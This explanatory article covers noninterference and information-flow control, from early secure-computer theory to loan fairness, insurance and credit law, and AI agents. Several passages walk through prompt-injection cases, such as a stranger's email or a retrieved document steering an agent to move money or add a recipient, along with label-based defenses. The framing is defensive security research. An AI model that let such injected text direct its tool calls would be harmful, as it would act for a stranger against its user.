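# Noninterference guarantees for AI decisions: controlling which inputs may influence which outcomes

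## What it means for an input not to influence a decision

A program satisfies noninterference for a given input if changing only that input never changes what the program decides. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to stop secrets leaking out of military and other shared computers. Researchers have since applied it to automated decisions about people. It also fits AI agents, which are programs that act for a user and read text written by strangers as they work.

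A barred input is information that is held for a good reason but that a rule excludes from a particular decision. For example, a bank that uses a program to approve or refuse loans needs an applicant's date of birth to identify them, but the applicant's age must not affect the decision. Similarly, a person might give an AI agent access to an email account and a bank account and ask it to summarise the day's messages, one of which is from a stranger and tells the agent to transfer money. The agent has to read that message to summarise it, but the message must not influence what the agent does with the bank account.

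### The definition

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, write the decision as a function P(g, u), where g is the barred input and u is everything else the program receives. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all values g₁ and g₂ of the barred input and for every u,

P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u).

For the bank, g is the applicant's age group, u is the rest of the application, and the output is "approve" or "refuse". For the email agent, g is the stranger's message, u is the user's request and anything else the user trusts, and the output is the agent's next action.

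A program fails the definition if g makes a difference at even one value of u, however rare that value may be. The definition also applies to programs that make random choices, because the random draws can count as part of u. The equation covers only the output designated as the decision, so a program that satisfies it by returning the same answer to everyone might still take longer over some applicants than others. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, list several such side channels, including running time, power use and whether the program finishes at all. They conclude that a system protects information only relative to a model of what observers can see. Most practical rules also need exceptions (the user may well want the agent to pay the amount printed on an invoice), and the strict equation is the baseline for defining them.

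Teuber and Beckert illustrate the definition with three small loan programs. Each receives an applicant's age group, one of ten, and a credit score from 1 to 10. The group number is the applicant's age in decades, so group 6 holds people in their sixties. The age-only program decides by age group alone. The score-only program approves anyone with a score of at least 6. The two-threshold program requires a score of at least 6 from applicants in groups below 6 and at least 8 from older applicants.

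| Program | Scores 1 to 5 | Scores 6 and 7 | Scores 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-only | answer depends on group | answer depends on group | answer depends on group |
| Score-only | all refused | all approved | all approved |
| Two-threshold | all refused | groups below 6 approved, the others refused | all approved |

With ten groups and ten scores, there are only 100 possible inputs, so a tester can run them all. The age-only program fails because it gives groups 0 and 1 opposite answers at every score. The score-only program passes. The two-threshold program treats all ages alike at eight of the ten scores, but it still fails because at a score of 7, a 55-year-old gets the loan and a 65-year-old does not.

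### From shared computers to labels on data

The name "noninterference" and its first formal definition come from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. In their setting, many users give commands to one machine, and one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects the outputs the second group receives. The formal definition compares two runs of the machine, one on the full sequence of commands and one with the first group's commands deleted. The property holds if, for every sequence of commands, the second group's outputs are the same in both runs. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the deletion step a "purge" and traces the idea to earlier work by Feiertag, Levitt and Robinson.

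Purging commands differs slightly from swapping one value of g for another. For the email agent, a purge compares a day on which the stranger wrote with a day on which no message came. The equation P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) covers that comparison if "no message" is a possible value of g, and it also covers comparisons between two different messages.

A definition of this kind gives no method for building a program that meets it. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) had already provided much of that method. It gives every piece of data a security class, or label, and specifies which other labels information may flow to from each label. The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret, and forbids only the flow from secret to public. In a richer scheme, for a database of medical, financial and criminal records, each label is a set of record types. A value computed from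 a medical record and a financial record then carries the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places cleared for both.

The scheme gives the result of a computation the least label that covers the labels of all its inputs. An ordering is a lattice if any two labels have such a least cover and a greatest label that lies below both. Denning argues that this structure is hardly an extra assumption, since it follows from what flow means. If a program may copy a into b and then b into c, forbidding it to copy a directly into c would be inconsistent, so permission to flow has to be transitive. Transitivity also simplifies checking. If each step of a program respects the labels, the whole sequence does too, so a checker can examine the program one statement at a time.

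Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, turned this into a procedure that a compiler can carry out as it translates a program into machine instructions, before the program runs. They also found that no procedure can always determine whether any execution of a program produces a forbidden flow, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their procedure therefore enforces a stricter condition, that the program's text contain no forbidden flow, even in parts that can never execute. For example, it rejects a program that copies a secret only if x is both zero and nonzero. A certificate from this procedure is reliable, but a program that is refused one may still be harmless.

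### Secrets and untrusted data

Denning's labels recorded how secret a piece of data was, to protect confidentiality by keeping information from reaching the wrong destinations. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that the same method protects integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from affecting trusted actions. The equation is the same, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted action" in place of "public output". The email agent is a case of integrity. The bank's program is, at least formally, a case of confidentiality, because age is the secret and the loan decision is a public output that must reveal nothing about it.

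An AI agent of this kind consists of a language model and ordinary software. The model receives text, including the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far, and produces more text. The planner is the part of the agent that decides what to do next, and in many designs it is the language model itself. A tool call is the planner's output in a fixed format, such as an instruction to send a given sum to a given account, which the surrounding software carries out. In prompt injection, the attack in the opening example, someone places text in an email, web page or document so that the model will follow that person's instructions instead of the user's. The attack is possible because the user's request and the stranger's words reach the model as text through the same channel. Noninterference for the agent means that no wording of the stranger's message changes which tool the planner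 calls or what it puts into the call.

Sabelfeld and Myers point out that integrity is not fully symmetric with confidentiality, because a program can damage integrity without any outside influence, simply by computing something wrongly. For example, an agent that sent the user's whole balance to the first name in the address book every morning, whatever the messages contained, would satisfy noninterference. The property prevents a stranger from influencing the action, but it doesn't guarantee that the action is a good one.

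### Influence without copying

A programmer who wants to check that age never reaches the loan decision might look for statements that copy the age variable or calculate with it. That search would not flag the following program by Fenton, which Denning reproduces and whose variables are renamed here for the loan case. The variable "older" is true for applicants in group 6 and above.

```
refuse := false
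flag   := false
if not older then flag := true
if not flag then refuse := true
```

If the applicant is older, the third line leaves "flag" false, and the fourth sets "refuse" to true. If the applicant is younger, the third line sets "flag" to true, and the fourth leaves "refuse" false. Either way, "refuse" ends up equal to "older". Yet the program assigns only the constants true and false, and no statement copies "older". Denning calls copying a value or computing with it an explicit flow. The program above has only implicit flows, in which a value determines which statements run.

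Denning used the program to expose a weakness in systems that update labels as a program runs (methods now known as taint tracking). Such a system might raise a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. For an older applicant, the third line makes no assignment, so "flag" keeps its public label. The fourth line then branches on "flag", and "refuse" comes out public too. For a younger applicant, "flag" receives the secret label, but the fourth line makes no assignment, so "refuse" is still public. In both runs, the system attaches a public label to an exact copy of the secret. It misses the leak because it responds only to executed assignments, while the absence of an assignment also reveals information. Denning's repair is to have the compiler work out beforehand which variables a branch could change, and to raise their labels whether or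 not the branch runs.

### Why one run cannot show a violation

The difficulty extends beyond this monitor. Suppose an auditor has a single entry from the bank's log, showing that an applicant in group 7 with a score of 7 was refused. The two-threshold program produces that entry, but so would a program that refuses everyone with a score below 8, regardless of age. The auditor can't tell from the entry which program made the decision, so can't tell whether the rule was broken. The auditor needs another run with the same score and a different group. If an applicant in group 5 with a score of 7 is approved, the two runs together show that the program violates the rule.

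Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave this difference a general form. Many requirements on software are conditions on single runs, which they call trace properties. An example is "The program never writes to the network after reading a file." A system satisfies a trace property if every run meets the condition. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, their term for a condition on the whole set of runs. Whether one run is acceptable depends on which others the system can produce. In one of their examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which of these it will do. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If a programmer then narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret completely, even though every remaining run was already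 possible in the original. Removing runs cannot make a system violate a trace property it already satisfies, because the remaining runs still meet the condition.

A tester can prove a violation with two runs that differ only in the barred input but produce different decisions. Proving by testing alone that no violation exists requires running the program on every combination of inputs, which is feasible for the loan programs, with their 100 combinations, but not for a program that reads free text.

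### Reading, omitting and ignoring an input

Access control, the usual protection for sensitive data, restricts who may read a file or use a function. As Sabelfeld and Myers observe, it does not limit what a program does with the data after reading it. Granting access only to programs that will not misuse the data would require identifying those programs, which is the original problem. Access control is also a condition on single runs, in Clarkson and Schneider's terms, since a system can check each request against a table of permissions when the request arrives. Rushby criticizes the security models built on access control for describing a mechanism without stating its goal, which makes it easy to construct systems that satisfy such a model and are obviously insecure. Neither opening case could rely on access control alone, because the bank needs the date of birth and the agent needs to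 read the mail.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the barred input g. A program that never receives g cannot respond to changes in it, so omission guarantees noninterference, but the definition does not require it. For example, German employers compute wage tax with a program that reads the employee's religion because it also computes church tax. The program needs that input, but the wage tax should be the same whatever its value. Teuber and Beckert stress that, under their definition, a program may process the barred input as long as the outcome does not depend on it.

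Omission and noninterference are both limited because they consider g only as a named input, with everything in u held fixed. If age has already affected the credit score, the program that uses only the score passes the test, yet the applicant's age still affects the outcome. Describing that kind of influence requires a model of how the inputs are produced.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how that variable arises from its causes. Some causes are background factors, which have no equations, and no variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Teuber and Beckert give a toy model for the loan case, which they say they do not claim is true. In it, background factors directly determine age group and income. The rank of the applicant's zip code depends on one further background factor for people below age group 6 and on another for everyone else, and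 older people tend to live in higher-ranked areas. The credit score is the income plus the zip-code rank.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting the group to 6 changes the zip code, and through it the score, because their equations still apply, but it doesn't change income. A counterfactual applies an intervention to a particular person. It keeps the background factors that produced that person, sets the group to a different value, and recomputes everything that depends on the group. Suppose a younger applicant has an income of 3 and a zip-code rank of 2. The score is 5, and the score-only program refuses the loan. If the same applicant had been older, the zip-code rank might have been 5 and the score 8, and the program would have approved the loan. Age can therefore change the decision even though the program satisfies noninterference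 with the score held fixed. Whether that matters depends on whether influence through the zip code is acceptable. The theory of path-specific effects treats such routes separately.

### Equal rates and equal treatment

It is tempting to test for influence by comparing acceptance rates between groups. If every group has the same rate of acceptance, so that the outcome is statistically independent of group, the program satisfies what the fairness literature calls demographic parity. Teuber and Beckert prove that noninterference implies it on one condition: group and the other inputs must themselves be independent. Write G and U for the group and the other inputs of a randomly chosen applicant, and let [P(g, u) = d] stand for 1 if the program returns decision d on those inputs and for 0 if it does not. Then:

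```
Pr[P(G,U) = d | G = g₁]
  = Σ over u of  Pr[U = u | G = g₁] · [P(g₁,u) = d]
  = Σ over u of  Pr[U = u] · [P(g₁,u) = d]     (independence)
  = Σ over u of  Pr[U = u] · [P(g₂,u) = d]     (noninterference)
  = Pr[P(G,U) = d | G = g₂]
```

The last step uses independence again, in the other direction, and the argument fails without it. Suppose that 70 percent of group 4 but only 40 percent of group 7 have a score of 6 or more. The score-only program then accepts the two groups at those different rates, yet it still satisfies noninterference because any two people with the same score get the same answer. Independence is a strong assumption for real populations, and Teuber and Beckert themselves call it perhaps too strong for fairness analysis.

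Equal acceptance rates do not imply noninterference, even when the protected attribute is independent of the other inputs. Teuber and Beckert describe a lender whose program looks at the applicant's gender and the amount requested, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 for either gender. Applicants of one gender get the loan only if they ask for 5 or less, and applicants of the other only if they ask for more than 5. Each gender has an acceptance rate of one half, so an auditor who compared only those rates would find nothing wrong. But for every amount, the program accepts one gender and refuses the other, which violates noninterference.

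## Writing the rule for one decision and its exceptions

Nobody can check the equation P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) until someone names the decision it covers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), for example, an insurer in the European Union may know a customer's sex and use it to calculate reserves, price reinsurance and target advertising, but the customer's sex may not change the premium they pay. A rule against using sex anywhere would forbid most of these uses, so the rule must be limited to the individual premium.

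The rule's author names the decision, lists every input the program receives, and marks each one as free, barred or conditionally allowed. A free input may influence the decision in any way. For a conditionally allowed input, the author also states when it may influence the decision, or in which direction. The list must be complete, because any input the author forgets to bar ends up in u, and the equation lets everything in u influence the outcome.

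### A loan decision

United States credit law supplies most of the entries for a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on certain grounds, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) spells out the details in Regulation B. The table below applies the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* to a statistical scoring program's decision whether to approve an ordinary consumer loan.

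| Input | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | barred | |
| Age | conditional | may count, but not against anyone aged 62 or over |
| Marital status | conditional | may count only in working out the lender's legal rights, such as a spouse's interest in the collateral |
| Income from public assistance | conditional | the lender may ask, for example, how long the applicant will stay eligible for it |
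| Other income | conditional | amount and likely duration may count, but the lender may not discount income merely because it comes from part-time work or a pension |
| Immigration status | free | |
| Credit history | free | any limits on acceptable references must be the same for all applicants |
| A telephone in the applicant's home | free | |
| A telephone listing in the applicant's name | barred | |

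The bank's check of the applicant's identity is a separate decision with its own table, in which date of birth is free.

The entry for age differs in form from noninterference. The CFPB requires a scoring system to give older applicants at least as many points as the most favored class of younger ones. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, the condition for every age a of 62 or more, every age b below 62 and every u is

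P(a, u) ≥ P(b, u).

Noninterference would require the two sides to be equal. The inequality lets a lender favor older applicants, and it doesn't limit how the lender treats a 25-year-old compared with a 45-year-old.

The two-threshold program fails even this weaker condition, since it refuses a 75-year-old with a score of 7 and approves a 55-year-old with the same score. Teuber and Beckert suggest a possible reason for such a program: an older borrower may have to repay faster, before retirement, and so may need a higher score. They make no claim about whether the practice is legal or moral. Regulation B addresses the same concern more narrowly. It lets a lender that judges applications individually, without a statistical score, consider whether an applicant's income, including retirement income, will support the loan until its term ends. An elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year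 mortgage with 5 percent down but might qualify for a shorter one. That exception depends on the loan and the applicant's circumstances, whereas the program applies its higher threshold to everyone in group 6 and above, even for a six-month loan.

### An agent's message

A single action by an AI agent may need different rules for its different parts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a send_message tool, which takes a recipient and a message text. One rule requires that only trusted data influence the decision to call the tool and the choice of recipient, but allows the text to depend on untrusted data, such as web search results. A second rule lets the agent include confidential information in a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

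| Input | Whether to send, and to whom | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | free | free |
| A trusted directory | conditional: may supply the address of a recipient the user has allowed | free |
| Strangers' emails and web pages | barred | free |
| Trusted but confidential files | free | conditional: every recipient must be allowed to read them |

The entry for the directory follows an example in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). A user has allowed an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, while a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory only settles a choice within the permission the user gave. Copying in Bob would require a wider permission, which the document has no authority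 to grant.

In the equation, the agent's output consists of the tool, the recipient and the text. The tool and the recipient must stay the same for every wording of a stranger's message, but the text may vary. A stranger can therefore still get a false figure into the summary that Alice receives. The rule has to allow this because a summary of strangers' messages must depend on their content. If the recipient is another AI agent, though, the text should still carry its untrusted label when it arrives. Costa and colleagues enforce their rule in the software around the language model rather than relying on the model to follow it.

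### Why strict noninterference is often impossible

A password checker has to violate the strict equation to work. Let g be the stored password and u the typed word. When u is "maple", the program should answer yes if g is "maple" and no if g is "cedar", so changing only the secret changes the output. Noninterference would require the same answer in both cases. Rejecting a wrong guess also reveals information about the password. Teuber and Beckert point out that if there are only three possible passwords, an attacker who guesses wrong once has an even chance of guessing right the next time.

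Agents run into the same problem with confidential data. Costa and colleagues conclude that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from making any tool call with publicly visible effects once an earlier call may have read a secret. For example, an agent that had looked at a private calendar could not reply to an invitation, since even "I'm busy on Tuesday" depends on the calendar. They settle for a weaker property that blocks explicit flows of secret data but allows the choice and order of tool calls to leak some information.

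### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets secret data out. Endorsement is the equivalent exception for integrity, and it lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sort declassification policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For the password checker, the system might release one bit, which shows whether the guess matches. Only the login program may release it, only at the step that compares the guess with the password, and at most five times an hour.

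A policy that leaves one of these questions open can fail badly. Each password check reveals only one bit, but an attacker with unlimited guesses can try every password. Even a strict limit on guesses is useless if another program on the same machine is allowed to print the password file.

Agent libOS, a system for running long-lived AI agents (Zhang, 2026), has an exception that answers all four questions. Before an agent can send certain highly sensitive data outside, a person must approve that particular release. The approval is tied to the agent process that will send the data, the recipient, the exact payload and the versions of the sources it came from. Sending the data uses up the approval, and the sources keep their secret labels. The agent needs a new approval to send a different payload or to send the same one again. Such specific approvals take up the user's time, and a user who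 has to approve many releases may stop reading the requests. Costa and colleagues call this problem confirmation fatigue and raise it about approval prompts in general.

The four questions also apply to endorsement. Suppose a user wants an agent to pay invoices that arrive by email. The user could endorse only the amount due on each invoice, for a single payment to a supplier on an existing list, up to a ceiling. The agent still couldn't use the account number printed on the invoice, because a forged invoice could otherwise redirect the money.

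A policy can restrict what the agent endorses by restricting its format. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text where it would reject free text, because a stranger can then influence the action by at most one bit. They also rank a choice from a fixed list below free text, because it carries a bounded amount of information. Zhou and Zhang describe a case where restricting the format is not enough. A workflow accepts only "yes" or "no" from a source on whether a draft is approved for external release, but that single bit decides whether confidential data leaves the organization. The format keeps an attacker from inserting new instructions, but somebody still has to check that the source has the authority to approve the release. Zhou and Zhang seem right about this, since the harm from a wrong bit depends on the decision it controls and can't be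 judged from the size of the answer.

### Robust declassification

An attacker can also try to exploit an exception that allows secrets to be released. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a payslip to a landlord, which deliberately releases confidential data. If a stranger's email could make the agent send the payslip somewhere else, the stranger would be exploiting the same exception. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that untrusted data influence neither whether a release happens nor what it reveals. An attacker who can change the untrusted data then learns no more than one who only observes.

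This is also a noninterference rule, in which untrusted data must not influence the decision to release information. An ordinary password checker breaks it because the user, whom the system does not yet trust, chooses which guess the program tests. To allow the check, the rule's author has to endorse the guess as well as declassify the answer.

Costa and colleagues connect this idea to their two rules for agents. The first requires every consequential action to come from trusted data, and the second restricts who may read what the agent sends. An agent that enforces only the first rule can still send a secret to someone who should not have it, but only when trusted instructions led it to do so. Costa and colleagues argue that such a release can be assumed to be intentional, and they call this a form of robust declassification. They acknowledge elsewhere that a language model can misread its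 user even when all the data is trusted, which weakens this assumption. If an agent enforces only the second rule, a prompt injection could still trigger a message, but the message could not carry a secret to anyone who was not allowed to read it.

In *Agent libOS*, permission to release a secret never makes the data trusted. An action with a minimum integrity requirement must meet it even if a person has approved the release. Otherwise, a user who agreed to share a document would also be vouching for every instruction inside it.

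### Exceptions written as classes

Another way to write exceptions is to sort the possible inputs into classes beforehand. Teuber and Beckert call the sorting function R a restricted classification. It assigns a class R(g, u) to every combination of barred and other inputs. A program satisfies restricted information flow if, for all g₁, g₂ and u,

R(g₁, u) = R(g₂, u) implies P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u).

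Two sets of inputs in the same class must get the same decision if they differ only in the barred input. The definition does not compare people whose other inputs differ, even if they are in the same class.

For the two-threshold program, Teuber and Beckert put applicants in group 6 and above with a score of 6 or 7 in an exception class, and everyone else in an ordinary class. At a score of 7, the program approves all the younger applicants, who are in the ordinary class, and refuses all the older ones, who are in the exception class. At the eight scores other than 6 and 7, everyone is in the ordinary class and age makes no difference. The program therefore satisfies restricted information flow for this R, although it violates strict noninterference.

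Conditional information flow, a looser version, lets the program use the barred input freely under a stated condition. The equation has to hold only between inputs that both fall outside that condition. Suppose the higher threshold started at group 8 instead of group 6, while the exception still covered group 6 and above. At a score of 7, the program would approve a 65-year-old and refuse an 85-year-old. This satisfies conditional information flow, because both applicants fall under the exception, but it violates restricted information flow, because they belong to the same class and get different answers. Even outside the exception, the program may use the fact that an applicant does not fall under it, which can reveal something about the applicant's group.

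Both properties make exceptions explicit, so an auditor can read R and ask whether each distinction is justified. A rule can also define exceptions by causal path, such as letting age influence a loan decision only through the applicant's zip code, but this requires a causal model.

### The correction on equal acceptance rates

Strict noninterference implies equal acceptance rates for all groups if group is independent of the other inputs. Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that, under the same assumption, their weaker properties imply equal acceptance rates for all groups within each class. Teuber and Beckert withdrew the claim in a published correction after Marco Favier found a counterexample.

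The counterexample has two groups, A and B, and one other input, U, which is true or false. All four combinations are equally likely, so group and U are independent. Class 0 contains members of A with U true and members of B with U false. Class 1 contains the other two combinations. The program returns U for class 0 and the opposite of U for class 1, where "true" means acceptance.

| Group | U | Class | Program returns | Decision |
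|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | U | accept |
| A | false | 1 | opposite of U | accept |
| B | true | 1 | opposite of U | refuse |
| B | false | 0 | U | refuse |

In both classes, the program accepts every member of A and refuses every member of B. Yet it satisfies restricted information flow, because the definition compares a member of A with a member of B only if they have the same value of U and are in the same class. No such pair exists here, since A is in class 0 and B is in class 1 when U is true, and they swap when U is false. Any program would therefore satisfy the definition here.

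The mistake in the proof was to assume that independence survives when one looks only at the members of a class. For a class r, the acceptance rate of group g is

```
Pr[accept | G = g, R = r]
  = Σ over u of  Pr[U = u | G = g, R = r] · [P(g,u) = accept]
```

To show that two groups have the same rate, the proof requires U to have the same probabilities in both groups within the class. U is true for half of A and half of B in the whole population, but selecting the members of class 0 leaves only members of A for whom U is true and members of B for whom it is false.

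The same error affects a less artificial case, the two-threshold program itself. Assume that all ten scores are equally likely at every age. Younger applicants in the ordinary class can have any score, and the program approves five of the ten, or 50 percent. Older applicants with scores of 6 or 7 are in the exception class, so those in the ordinary class can have only eight scores, and the program approves three of the eight, or 37.5 percent. Within the ordinary class, age doesn't affect any decision once the score is fixed, but the acceptance rates differ because the exception removes two scores from the older group.

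The claim does hold if the classes depend only on the barred attributes. Teuber and Beckert give the example of an employer who pays a fixed benefit to staff who are pregnant, disabled or recently hospitalized. All three are barred inputs, and one class contains everyone to whom at least one of them applies. If those attributes are independent of everything else that affects pay, they remain so within this class, and pay has the same distribution for each kind of member. The correction withdraws the example along with the rest of the material on restricted flow, but the argument is valid for this example. If the classes depend only on u, every group falls into the same class at each value of u, and the property becomes strict noninterference.

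According to the correction, the results on strict noninterference stand. The weaker definitions can still be used as rules about how a program treats people, as long as nobody takes a certificate for them as evidence of equal rates. An auditor who receives such a certificate should check which groups still share a class for each value of u, because the certificate is worthless if none do.

### Legal rules on permitted inputs

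Of the major legal examples, the EU's rule on insurance is the closest to noninterference. Under Directive 2004/113/EC, insurers' use of sex as a factor in their calculations must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. The directive originally let member states keep proportionate differences where statistics supported them, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, with effect from 21 December 2012. The European Commission interprets the rule as allowing insurers to collect and process a customer's sex as long as it doesn't change that customer's premiums or benefits, which is also how noninterference works.

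The insurance rule is narrower than noninterference in some respects. It covers only contracts made on or after that date, and it excludes occupational pensions. The Commission also accepts that insurers need to know a person's sex to assess certain health risks. For example, a family history of breast cancer implies a different risk for a woman than for a man, so a woman and a man with the same family history may pay different premiums. If u contains family history and g contains sex, this difference violates the strict equation.

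Noninterference permits an insurer to use anything in u, however closely it tracks sex, but the Commission allows correlated factors only if they are true risk factors in their own right. Under this test, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not base prices on the driver's height or weight.

US credit law moved closer to noninterference in 2026, when the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking criterion that fell more heavily on a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center, dates the test's wording to 1977. The CFPB published the rule removing it on April 22, 2026, and *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report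 to Congress, gives July 21 as the date it took effect. The amended text states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The score-only program satisfies noninterference, but it could have been open to challenge under the old text if its cutoff excluded far more of one group than another.

The current rule still goes further than noninterference. A neutral criterion is unlawful if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Two lenders could therefore run identical programs and only one of them would be breaking the law. The difference lies in why each lender chose the criterion, which no test of the program's inputs and outputs can establish. The rule's wording is also stricter about the use of data. Noninterference lets a program process an applicant's race if the answer never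 depends on it, but under Regulation B a creditor "shall not consider" race in any aspect of a credit transaction.

In other respects the US rule is narrower, since it permits the uses of age, marital status and public assistance in the table above. It also lets special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for people with a particular need, consider an otherwise prohibited characteristic when that characteristic determines eligibility. The 2026 rule restricted that exception too. Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

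These changes may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn them, according to an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A lender writing a table like the one above would therefore benefit from recording which version of the regulation it follows.

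The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead bases its limits on the purpose for which an organization collected the data. Article 5(1)(b) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as adopted, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. It treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. For other new purposes, the organization tests compatibility by considering factors such as how the new purpose relates to the old one, the context of collection and the consequences for the people concerned. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the test is unnecessary if the new use is based on consent or on a law that meets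 certain conditions.

Purpose limitation is wider than noninterference because it restricts the processing itself, whether or not any decision changes. For example, German employers record their employees' religion to calculate church tax. An employer who used those records to draw up a mailing list for a political campaign would very probably break the rule, even if every employee's pay stayed the same. Purpose limitation is also narrower than noninterference, because it does not limit how much the data may influence a decision within the stated purpose. If a bank tells applicants that it collects their age to assess their credit, purpose limitation alone does not stop age from deciding the outcome. Another law would have to forbid that.

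The compatibility test also requires a judgment about context and consequences, which a program cannot check the way it checks an equation. An organization that wants software to enforce purpose limitation has to make that judgment first and record the result as a list of permitted decisions for each piece of data.

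## Measuring how much influence remains

The age-only and two-threshold programs both violate noninterference, but the age-only program uses age at every score, while the two-threshold program uses it at only two of the ten scores. A lender who wants to compare them, or to check whether a new version improves on the last one, needs a numerical measure of age's influence. Teuber and Beckert require that such a measure be lowest when the program satisfies noninterference and rise as the program treats groups less equally. They start from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about a secret.

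### The chance of guessing the barred input

Early work used Shannon entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs, on average, to identify the secret. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can mislead. Suppose half of all users keep a default password and the rest choose at random from 2¹⁰⁰ others. The entropy is 51 bits, which looks very safe, yet an attacker who tries the default succeeds half the time. Researchers therefore introduced vulnerability, the probability that an attacker guesses the secret in one try.

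Conditional vulnerability, V, is that probability after the attacker has seen the decision and all the other inputs. As before, G is the barred input of a randomly chosen case and U is everything else. Teuber and Beckert assume that the two are independent and define

```
V = Σ over u  Σ over d  max over g of  Pr[G = g, U = u, P(G,U) = d]
```

For each combination of other inputs u and decision d, the attacker guesses the most probable value of g. The attacker's overall chance of guessing correctly is the sum, over all combinations, of the probability that the combination occurs and the guess is right.

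In their example, a password checker has three possible passwords, all equally likely, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/3. If the attacker first tries one password in the checker, that try is right with probability 1/3, and a wrong try leaves two passwords and an even chance on the next guess. The attacker's chance of guessing the password after one use of the checker is therefore V = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, double that of a blind guess.

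### Why the security measure fails for fairness

Teuber and Beckert show that V can miss severe discrimination against a small group. Suppose 98 percent of applicants belong to group A and 2 percent to group B, and all of them submit identical applications. The program approves a random 90 percent of group A and a share q of group B. Then

```
V = max(0.98 × 0.9, 0.02 × q) + max(0.98 × 0.1, 0.02 × (1 − q))
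  = 0.882 + 0.098
  = 0.98
```

The first term covers approvals and the second covers refusals. Group A supplies the larger number in both, so the attacker's best guess is always A. V is 0.98 whether the program approves 90 percent of group B or none of them.

The same thing happens whenever the program approves between about 2 and 98 percent of group A. Outside that range V can change, but by at most 0.02, because a blind guess already succeeds 98 percent of the time.

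V depends on both what the program reveals about a person's group and how easy the group was to guess without the program's output. Including ease of guessing makes sense for passwords, since an attacker would try the common ones first. But Teuber and Beckert argue that group size should not matter for fairness, because discrimination against 10 percent of the population is just as objectionable as discrimination against 50 percent.

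### Fairness spread

Their solution is to calculate V as if every group were the same size, and to convert the result into a measure they call fairness spread, S. It applies to decisions with two outcomes. Let μ(g, u) be the probability that the program approves a member of group g whose other inputs are u. Then

```
S = Σ over u  Pr[U = u] · (max over g of μ(g,u) − min over g of μ(g,u))
```

S is the gap in approval chance between the best-treated and worst-treated groups at each u, averaged over the applicants. It is 0 if group never changes anyone's chance of approval, and 1 if every applicant would be certain of approval in one group and certain of rejection in another. Group sizes do not appear in the formula. In the example with groups A and B, S is 0 if the program approves 90 percent of group B and 0.9 if it approves none of group B.

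Teuber and Beckert prove that, if G is uniformly distributed and independent of U,

S = |G| × V − 1,

where |G| is the number of groups. To see why, write n for that number. Each group then has probability 1/n, and the attacker's chance of success at a given u is

```
(1/n) · max μ(g,u) + (1/n) · max (1 − μ(g,u))
  = (1/n) · (1 + max μ(g,u) − min μ(g,u))
```

The second line follows because the group most likely to be refused is the one least likely to be approved. Averaging over u gives V = (1 + S)/n, which rearranges to the theorem. Existing security tools that calculate V can therefore also calculate S. The real groups can differ in size, because S is the same for any group sizes above zero.

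If the program makes no random choices and all values of u are equally likely too, V comes from counting:

```
V = (number of pairs (u, d) where some group with inputs u gets decision d) / (|U| × |G|)
```

The loan programs have ten scores and ten age groups, so the denominator is 100. A score adds one pair if everyone with that score gets the same answer, and two if the answer depends on age.

| Program | Scores with one answer | Scores with two answers | Pairs | V | S = 10 × V − 1 |
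|---|---|---|---|---|---|
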